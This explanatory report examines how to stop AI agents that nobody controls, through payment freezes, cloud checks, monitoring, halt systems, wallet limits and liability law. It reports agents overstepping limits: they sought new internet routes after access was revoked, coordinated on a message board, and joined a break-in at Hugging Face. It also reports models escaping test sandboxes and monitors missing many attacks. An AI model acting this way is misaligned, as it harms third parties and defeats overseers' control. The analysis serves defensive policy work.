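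Some blockchain assets can be frozen, but nobody can freeze every kind, and validators have rarely been willing to intervene. Sui's validators have frozen a thief's money. Marino and Juels's claim that blockchain accounts "can never be frozen" is too strong, since they describe stablecoin freezes themselves and concede that Ethereum's users once reversed a theft.

The two largest stablecoin issuers have frozen funds to enforce sanctions, so the mechanism works. There is no well-known case of an issuer freezing an uncontrolled agent's money. Recognising the agent's wallet would be the hard part, because a payment looks the same on the ledger whether a person or a program signed it. Marino and Juels worry that an agent doing routine trading might not stand out. They want researchers to look for patterns typical of agents and to adapt the fraud-detection tools that companies such as Chainalysis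 already use.

Signs of automation alone would be a poor reason to freeze a wallet, because many lawful traders use software. A mistaken freeze can leave an honest person without money for rent. Marino and Juels suggest a milder step. When a payment looks unusual, a platform that can freeze tokens would ask for proof of human approval, such as a fingerprint or face check on a phone. They also want research into how an agent might trick people into approving payments.

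That check would cause lawful users some delay and some loss of privacy. It would also inconvenience people who bought legitimate agents to avoid approving every payment. And it could only establish that somebody approved the payment. A person who had released a self-sovereign agent on purpose might gladly approve all of its purchases.

If an agent rents its computers, freezing its funds takes time to have an effect. An agent that had paid its host a month in advance could run for the rest of the month with no money. An agent on hacked computers doesn't pay for them, so a freeze might not stop it.

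### Cloud companies and chips

A cloud company can switch off the machine an agent is running on, which gives it more power than an exchange or access provider. It can see who pays for an account, how many machines the customer has started and how heavily those machines are being used. It can also check customers' identities before renting them powerful processors, and investigate accounts where no person seems to be making the decisions.

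There is only indirect evidence that identity checks work. Models in the 2025 RepliBench tests struggled with them, but current models are much more capable. The agents in newer replication experiments broke into computers instead of renting them. No published figures seem to exist for how often cloud companies notice purchases by unsupervised agents.

Automated purchases are normal in this business, so the bad ones are harder to spot. A shop's website may automatically rent extra machines on a busy afternoon and give them up in the evening. Providers need to know whether a person or company will answer for the account, and they can often find out by asking. This check would be a nuisance for small customers, and harder on people who lack the right documents or have good reason not to hand them over.

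Marino and Juels point out that an honest supplier could sell computing power to an agent without realising it. This is most likely when the sale goes through a smart contract, because the seller may have no say in who buys. Identity checks at the large cloud companies don't cover those sales.

Some proposals would build the control into the processor. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a 2024 plan from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that run only with a valid licence. If the licence lapsed, the chip would stop, no matter who had trained the model it was running. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need better protection against tampering and cooperation from the countries with access to advanced chips.

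Unlike most of the other measures, a licence could work against an agent that no AI company controls. The plan covers only the most advanced chips, so it would not affect the cheap Android devices on which Zhou and Freeman ran small models. It could also do serious harm to lawful users, because every business with such chips would depend on the body that issued the licences, and a mistake or a political decision by that body could stop the business's work.

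### OpenAI's safeguards after July 2026

The July incident showed OpenAI that revoking credentials wasn't enough to keep agents off the internet. When staff rebuilt the shared software store in early July, they removed exposed credentials, revoked those the agents had obtained and tightened access. According to OpenAI's published timeline, agents had found another way onto the internet through the new store by 8 July. Staff had closed the routes they knew about but left the same model running, so the agents still had the same reasons to look for others.

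OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that once the company understood what had happened, it paused the use of its frontier models in research computing clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then gradually resumed work under stricter rules. Untrusted programs now run in stronger sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and a single break-in shouldn't be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable. The store that agents had used as a message board was this kind of service.

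The new monitoring starts with small detectors that examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces. If they find something suspicious, they pass it to automated investigators, which use more computing power to read the model's reasoning and the commands it has run. The investigators look for unauthorised access, stolen data, destructive actions and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing in the system.

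For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing by default may matter more than the detectors. When an alert led staff to the message board in June, they let the test continue. Under the August rule, they would have had a reason to stop it if they were unsure whether the alert was false.

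For models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires this monitoring during any training or evaluation that involves tools. For Astra, a more capable model, it monitors all work that involves tools. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. A spokesperson said customers wouldn't be charged for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company hasn't said how much of its computing it monitors, so outsiders can't work out how much computing the monitoring uses in total. The stricter security also delayed research, and in August OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

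### The September failure and the 35-second halt

On 20 September, an agent in training at OpenAI found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to a chatbot on the internet. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent first reached the chatbot, and an employee acknowledged it within another three minutes. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, although OpenAI's August rule allowed only 30 minutes for a serious alert.

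Detection worked reasonably well that day, but efforts to stop the agent did not. OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and said it would never resume training the one behind the agent.

Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the Chinese financial journalist 卜 reports that someone from another team must write a dissent looking for flaws in the argument, that any of the senior reviewers can veto the run, and that training must pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The automatic pause wouldn't have helped on 20 September, because somebody did acknowledge the alert.

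In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and evaluation. OpenAI had its strongest models attack these environments, and the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. It is better for OpenAI to find such flaws itself than to learn of them from another company's security team. The results suggest that a firm's first design for an isolated environment probably has flaws.

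The halt system followed in November. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job using a model, including training, evaluation and data processing, and can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identity. The next time that job requests output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from stored copies of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it.

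If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. An agent therefore couldn't keep itself running by disabling the system, but an ordinary fault could interrupt a lot of harmless research. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs. The services that customers use run on separate systems, which OpenAI says it can already take offline.

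OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, includes these measures in a plan that runs from research to public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that training now runs without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet.

The 35 seconds start when a person or program decides to stop the job. On 20 September the alert alone took 12 minutes. If Control Room had existed and acted on the alert at once, the agent would have been online for just under 13 minutes instead of about two hours and 40 minutes. An agent can still do a lot in 13 minutes, so faster detection would now help more than a faster halt.

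Halting an agent also doesn't undo what it did elsewhere. Once the model is stopped, the agent makes no more decisions, but a program it started on someone else's server can keep running, and a password it published still works until the issuer cancels it. Even if OpenAI had stopped every agent within seconds, Hugging Face would still have had to clean its own systems.

In October 2026, Anthropic also cut off its models' internet access during internal evaluations, after they had behaved dangerously, including by targeting government websites, according to KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026). The company is also improving its monitoring and plans to report on its models' behaviour more often. Removing internet access is a crude measure, but it protects other people's websites even when monitoring misses dangerous behaviour. It probably makes some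 tests less realistic, since many customers will use the models with internet access.

### How much the monitors catch

The most informative published test of an AI company's monitoring is Anthropic's test of its own monitor. Axios reports that the company ran the monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, in work connected with its Claude Opus 4.6 model. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks on every run, caught eight on every run, and caught the other 12 only on some runs.

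Axios also says that the monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour, but that is true only of attacks the monitor caught at least once in ten tries. The chance of catching an attack on a single try was lower. If the monitor caught each of the 12 uncertain attacks only once in ten runs, its average success rate was

$$\frac{8 + 12 \times 0.1}{40} = 23\%$$

and if it caught each of them nine times in ten, the average was

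$$\frac{8 + 12 \times 0.9}{40} = 47\%$$

The monitor usually reads a real attack only once, so the true figure for this test is between a quarter and just under a half.

The test may understate or overstate how much Anthropic's monitors catch. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so they may have been harder to spot than most misbehaviour, and the monitors have had time to improve since. But METR, the evaluator whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic had fixed only some of them when Axios published its report.

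More encouragingly, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used the investigation to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so it was partly testing them on a case it had already studied. The September incident is a fairer test because it was new. The alert came in 12 minutes, though a single case can't show how many others the monitors missed.

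All of these monitors rely on the model's reasoning, its internal activity or the commands it runs. An access provider or a bank sees none of these, so Anthropic's results give little reason to expect that such companies would catch most uncontrolled agents.

### Limits on an agent's wallet

People who give an agent money can decide in advance how much it may spend and who can stop it. Marino and Juels list safeguards for researchers to develop, including limits on funding and spending, payments that need more than one signature, and closer monitoring of wallets known to belong to agents. They also suggest testing agents in a sandbox before giving them real money and making some transactions reversible.

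A spending limit is the simplest of these safeguards. A limit of $1,000 per payment would have prevented nearly all the loss when the agent Lobstar Wilde mistakenly gave away $441,000 worth of tokens. A daily limit also gives people time to notice a problem. With a limit of $500 a day, a thief or a malfunctioning agent would have needed 228 days to empty the original Spore.fun agent's $114,000 wallet.

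The same $500 limit would hardly affect the agent's survival, since an agent using a model that costs a dollar an hour needs only $24 a day. Spending limits protect the owner's money, but a limit low enough to stop an agent from running would also keep it from doing much useful work.

Requiring a second signature is stronger if the second signer exercises some judgement. Marino and Juels say this signer could be another, trusted AI agent, which would be cheaper than asking a person. But the July incident is a reason for caution. More than half of the agents that used the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, and one took another's message as permission to go ahead. Two agents built on the same model might well make the same mistake.

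A developer can also give a smart contract a kill switch, a function that lets the owner or a chosen group disable it. The code of most contracts can't be changed once they are on the ledger, so the developer has to include the switch beforehand. A disabled contract stops working but stays on the ledger.

Some customers won't like a kill switch. Some developers have locked themselves out of their agents' wallets to reassure buyers, and a kill switch gives them back some of that power. A thief who stole the key could also use it. Requiring several people to agree before the switch is used would reduce the danger but slow the response in an emergency.

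Companies can already buy tools for stopping agents that work inside them. Axios describes one called Agent Kill Switch, from the Salesforce subsidiary MuleSoft. An operator can use it to stop one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. The switch then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Connecting such a switch to the wallet monitoring that Marino and Juels propose would let a company suspend an agent automatically when its payments looked wrong. MuleSoft says a stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios reports no test of that claim.

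Allen and colleagues give a reason to prefer limits outside the model. They argue that guardrails on what a model reads and writes will become inadequate as agents gain access to more infrastructure, so developers need protection in the surrounding system as well. A spending limit that a contract enforces is protection of this kind, because it still applies if someone talks the agent into a foolish payment. Allen and colleagues don't treat the problem as solved. They name unstoppable agents and rogue smart contracts as dangers, and say that researchers still have to find out which threats are realistic and which remedies work. (Ari Juels edited that survey and co-wrote the paper on wallets, so the two aren't independent opinions.)

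All of these limits apply to a particular wallet, contract or company account, and they restrain an agent because its developer gave it that wallet and set the rules first. Marino and Juels point out that an agent might learn to use cryptocurrency without anyone giving it access, in which case its wallet would have no developer's limits. They therefore recommend testing all agents for this ability, including those that aren't supposed to handle money. They also say that safeguards will often have to be in place before an agent obtains access. A person who deliberately released a self-sovereign agent could leave the safeguards out.

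### Copies beyond a company's reach

Control Room can stop a model because every research job gets each output from OpenAI's own computers. A copy of an openly released model runs entirely on somebody else's machine, so the company that trained it can't stop it by cutting off access. The company can take the weights off its website, but it can't delete the copies that people have already downloaded, and it usually doesn't know where they are.

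A developer would also be unable to halt copies of a closed model if its weights leaked. OpenAI has tightened access to its weights and built a way to halt its models, but the halt works only while the weights stay where they are. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to soon be as capable as the models in the July incident. Its halt system could not stop an agent built on one of them.

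Stan compares several laws that US politicians have proposed for shutting AI down. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which Senator Rand Paul blocked in September, would leave control of the switch to the companies. That same month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works.

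Requiring regular checks is sensible, given that OpenAI's automatic stop failed two days after Newsom signed the order. But an order to an AI company helps only if the company can carry it out. Stan, citing Bloomberg, notes that large models run across many data centres designed to keep working when one part fails, and that the company may not control all of them. If the model is open, the company may control none of them. The order would then have to go to the computer's owner, who could be a hosting company with staff on call or someone who doesn't know that a model is running on their infected TV box.

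## Who is responsible for an agent or contract that nobody runs

A shutdown order, a fine or an arrest warrant needs a recipient. Hu and Rong argue that an agent built on ledgers and TEEs may leave the authorities with nobody able to comply. They borrow the phrase "problem of many hands" from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who was writing about large organisations in which so many officials contribute to a decision that none of them clearly answers for it. Here, the developer may have given up the keys, the computer's owner can't see inside the TEE, and the ledger's validators rarely look at what a transaction is for, so each can refer a court to someone else.

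Hu and Rong also list four obstacles from earlier work with a colleague. No single country's law covers an agent that operates in many, its design resists outside control, punishing the person who launched it may not stop it, and nobody can sue it because it isn't a legal person. These obstacles predate AI agents, since all four applied to the Mozi botnet, which still infects devices years after China arrested its creators. They are also less absolute than Hu and Rong suggest, because a court can order a hosting company to unplug a machine without knowing what the machine is computing. That doesn't help if the authorities can't find the machine, or if the harmful program is a contract that runs on every node of a ledger.

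### Tornado Cash and the sanctions

Tornado Cash is a program of the second sort. It is a set of Ethereum contracts that work as a mixer, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users pay into a shared pool from one wallet and later withdraw to another, so people reading the ledger can't easily match the two. Some people use it for ordinary privacy, others to launder stolen money. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which barred Americans from using it. Fidelity's *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*, a Reuters story, says the Treasury had concluded that the mixer helped launder more than $455 million stolen by Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group.

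Six Tornado Cash users sued over the sanctions, with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The sanctions rested on a law that lets the government block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, so the main question was whether the contracts were property. The district court decided that they were. According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, the court held that the organisation behind Tornado Cash had an interest in the contracts because they brought in revenue. The court also compared the contracts to vending machines, which make sales without a shopkeeper.

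An appeals court reversed this on 26 November 2024 in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. Judge Don Willett's opinion held that the contracts were not property because nobody could own them. In a passage quoted by the cryptocurrency writer Molly White, the court noted that more than a thousand volunteers had taken part in a procedure that permanently removed anyone's power to update or control the code. Nobody could keep anyone else from using it either, so the sanctions didn't stop the North Koreans from withdrawing their money. The court also found that everything listed in the Treasury's own definition of property was something a person could own, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation.

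Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) reports that the court distinguished these contracts from a vending machine because they have no owner. The US Treasury did not appeal. In its *Notice* (2025), it told the district court that it had taken Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. The delisting covered the website and the contracts, but Roman Semenov, one of the developers, stayed on the list, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* (2025).

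The ruling has limits. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* points out that the court distinguished these contracts from ones that somebody can change, and didn't decide whether the Treasury could sanction Tornado Cash as an organisation. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) describes changeable contracts as ones an operator can update, disconnect or otherwise modify. The contracts that UNC5142 used for its malware would probably count as changeable, since the group kept replacing the data in them.

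An AI agent is even further from the facts of this case. People can own cryptocurrency and computers, so an agent's money and the machine it runs on are both property. It would be difficult to establish whose money it is. An agent is neither a foreign country nor a foreign national, so the Treasury would probably have to show that some foreign person or group still had an interest in the wallet before it could use the same law.

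### The prosecutions of Pertsev and Storm

Prosecutors had more success with the people who built Tornado Cash. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of its three founders, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), the Dutch judiciary's summary, traces $1.2 billion of the laundered money to 36 thefts and gives a total of $2.2 billion under a looser count. The court also confiscated his Porsche and about €1.9 million in cryptocurrency.

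Pertsev said that he had wanted to give people privacy and that the technology made it impossible for him to prevent abuse. The court replied that if he had wanted the power to act against abuse, "he should have built it in". It found that he knew about the thefts, because he had discussed them in chat groups, and that he kept improving the service until his arrest in August 2022.

His appeal lawyer, Judith de Boer, compares this to blaming a car manufacturer for a getaway car. The comparison leaves out what the court said about Pertsev's knowledge and his continuing work. The DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026) reports a better argument from her, which asks whether whoever wrote code that nobody can change is responsible forever for what strangers do with it. The fund, which campaigns on Pertsev's side, reports that he left detention in early 2025 to work on his appeal.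 At the time of writing, the court had not set a hearing date, and his supporters hoped for one in 2027.

In the United States, prosecutors charged Semenov and the third founder, Roman Storm, in 2023. They alleged that Tornado Cash lacked controls against money laundering even though its founders knew about the unlawful use, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

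Neither conviction stopped the program that did the harm, and as de Boer remarked, people are still using the contracts. The cases may, however, discourage other developers from launching something similar, which would be useful.

The usual case is simpler because someone runs the service. In September 2026, Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reported that an appeals court had upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated another mixer, Bitcoin Fog. One issue was whether the forensic evidence linking him to the mixer was reliable enough, and the court accepted that evidence.

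### Who counts as a money transmitter

The charge on which the jury convicted Storm comes from rules about handling other people's money. In 2013 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued guidance that sorted people who deal in virtual currency into users, exchangers and administrators. A user spends the currency on their own behalf, an exchanger trades it as a business, and an administrator issues it and can take it out of circulation. Unlike users, exchangers and administrators are money transmitters, which have to register, keep controls against money laundering and report suspicious activity.

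FinCEN's 2019 guidance classed mixing services as money transmitters but excluded people who only supply mixing software. Allen and colleagues say the Storm case relied on this guidance. They explain that the argument depends much more on the work of keeping a service going, which resembles running a regulated business, than on having written the contracts.

An agent that pays its own hosting bills from its own wallet looks most like a user. Regulators mainly apply these rules where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and an agent that earns and spends only cryptocurrency may never make such an exchange. If the agent started moving other people's money for a fee, it would be acting as a money transmitter, but somebody would have to register and maintain the required controls. Allen and colleagues ask "who is the operator?" when an agent funds, launches and runs services by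 itself. They leave the question open and say it is unclear whom enforcement would reach if no human directs the payments.

The August 2026 survey had to rely on guidance that FinCEN wrote for people and companies. The AI Kill Switch Act, the shutdown bill that followed the Hugging Face break-in, doesn't fill this gap because it would direct orders to companies. A regulator looking for an operator would probably start with whoever launched the agent, then look for anyone who shares its profits.

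### Liability for those who launch an agent or profit from it

Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a product liability suit against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. Treating AI as a product works when a company made the chatbot and still runs it. If a self-sovereign agent had been copying and altering itself for a year, it would be much harder to show that something its developer did caused the harm.

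Qu and colleagues want people who materially enable such an agent or benefit from it to keep some liability, especially if they left out safeguards that the law required. This would have been easy to apply to the best-known agents with wallets, since Andy Ayrey has never hidden his connection with Truth Terminal and Spore.fun's developers gave interviews. "Enable" would need a careful definition, though, or it could cover a hosting company that rented out a machine in good faith.

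The rule would miss someone who released an agent anonymously and took none of its income. Qu and colleagues accept that people with ideological or malicious motives may not fear the law, particularly if launching an agent costs them little. But some of those who have told Dean Ball they intend to release such agents are wealthy and told him in person, so the prospect of a large damages award might well make them hesitate.

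### A bond, a wallet and a limited legal personality

Another proposal is to hold the agent itself legally responsible. Qu and colleagues describe a limited legal personality, comparable to a company's, under which people could sue an agent, courts could fine it or order it to stop, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond (money set aside in advance to pay for harm). Their reason is that courts need a defendant with assets in order to award compensation, and they don't argue that agents deserve rights.

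An agent's assets may be small compared with the losses it causes. Spore.fun's original agent held about $114,000 in May 2025, which would cover just over 1% of a $10 million loss. A larger bond would help, but somebody would have to put up the money, and an insurer would probably ask who could stop the agent before agreeing to cover it. Having to answer that question might do more good than the payout, but owners who meant harm would never apply for cover.

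The comparison with a company is also imperfect, because a court can punish directors who ignore its orders but can't jail an agent. An order addressed to the agent works only if the agent obeys or the authorities can take its money. Qu and colleagues therefore suggest attaching the duties to the assets, for instance by ensuring that authorities can freeze or seize the agent's funds. This is feasible for the large stablecoins but not for bitcoin.

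Qu and colleagues worry that full personhood would let someone release a harmful agent, have it take the blame and keep their own money safe. Limited personhood would reduce this problem, since the people behind the agent would also be liable. Some of the problem would remain, because a victim who can collect from a bond has less reason to spend years pursuing the person who launched the agent.

### Identity numbers for agents

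In his plan on Hyperdimensional, Ball would start by giving each agent a permanent identification number, similar to an American's Social Security number. If an agent worked for someone, its number would be linked to that person, whom the law could hold responsible for negligent or malicious use. A self-sovereign agent's number would not be linked to a person. If such an agent committed crimes, businesses could blacklist it and the authorities could freeze its assets, while law-abiding agents could continue trading.

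People would need identifiers too. To protect anonymous speech, Ball suggests that the system could confirm that a human runs a social media account without revealing which human. He would not let anonymous accounts have access to large amounts of computing power. He would also keep self-sovereign agents from buying houses or operating bulldozers, at least by default.

An agent, unlike a person, may be able to copy itself and apply for a second number. Ball considers giving one number to a whole family of models, so that crimes by some agents could get every self-sovereign agent built on the same model blacklisted. He thinks this might encourage the AI agents that do research at AI companies to make their successors behave well. But it would also punish agents that had done nothing wrong, and it would be hard to enforce for an open model, which anyone can alter. If each running agent had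 its own number instead, a blacklisted agent could try to register again under a new one.

Hu and Rong mention early efforts of this kind, including the ledger standard ERC-8004 and "Know Your Agent" schemes, which treat an agent's identity and reputation as a basis for governing it. Most ERC-8004 registrations so far have not led to an active agent. Ball admits that nobody is close to building what he has in mind. He expects the US government to fail if it leads the work, and thinks a start-up or non-profit that doesn't exist yet may be better placed to lead it.

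### Whether to ban self-sovereign agents

Ball expects politicians to want a complete ban and thinks it would mostly be a mistake. He argues that barring all self-sovereign agents from lawful work would leave crime as their only way to pay for their computers. He compares this to the War on Drugs, which worsened many of the drug trade's problems. He would act against the rogue agents and give the others a reason to stay within the law.

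The comparison is only partly convincing. Drug dealers kept their customers after prohibition, but an agent that lost its lawful income might run out of money, since even a successful agent's margins seem thin. A ban could therefore leave fewer agents, with a larger share of them involved in crime. Whether that is better depends on how many agents can fund themselves through crime, which nobody knows yet.

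A serious objection to tolerating agents that nobody runs is that it could make the dangerous ones harder to stop. Hosting companies would get used to customers that no human controls, so an unexplained purchase by a machine would no longer be a warning sign. Qu and colleagues, who don't call for a ban, warn that an agent launched for harmless purposes could drift into illegal work if it found that this paid better. By then it might have savings and copies in several countries. Under a ban, a company that discovered an agent nobody runs could switch it off at once, without first working out whether it was dangerous.

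Ball would rely on the blacklist, but the blacklist requires the identity system. Opening the economy to self-sovereign agents before that system exists would bring the risks without the protection. A ban has the same problem to a lesser degree, because companies enforcing it would still have to distinguish an agent without an owner from one whose owner is temporarily inactive.

Ball also says that self-sovereign agents are inevitable whatever governments do. A commenter on his essay called it outrageous that people at AI companies keep describing the danger as inevitable and waiting for someone else to make them stop. Ball allows that people may one day regard the deliberate release of such agents as a crime. A law against releasing them could coexist with tolerance for existing agents that behave well, and police could at least look for the person who released an agent.
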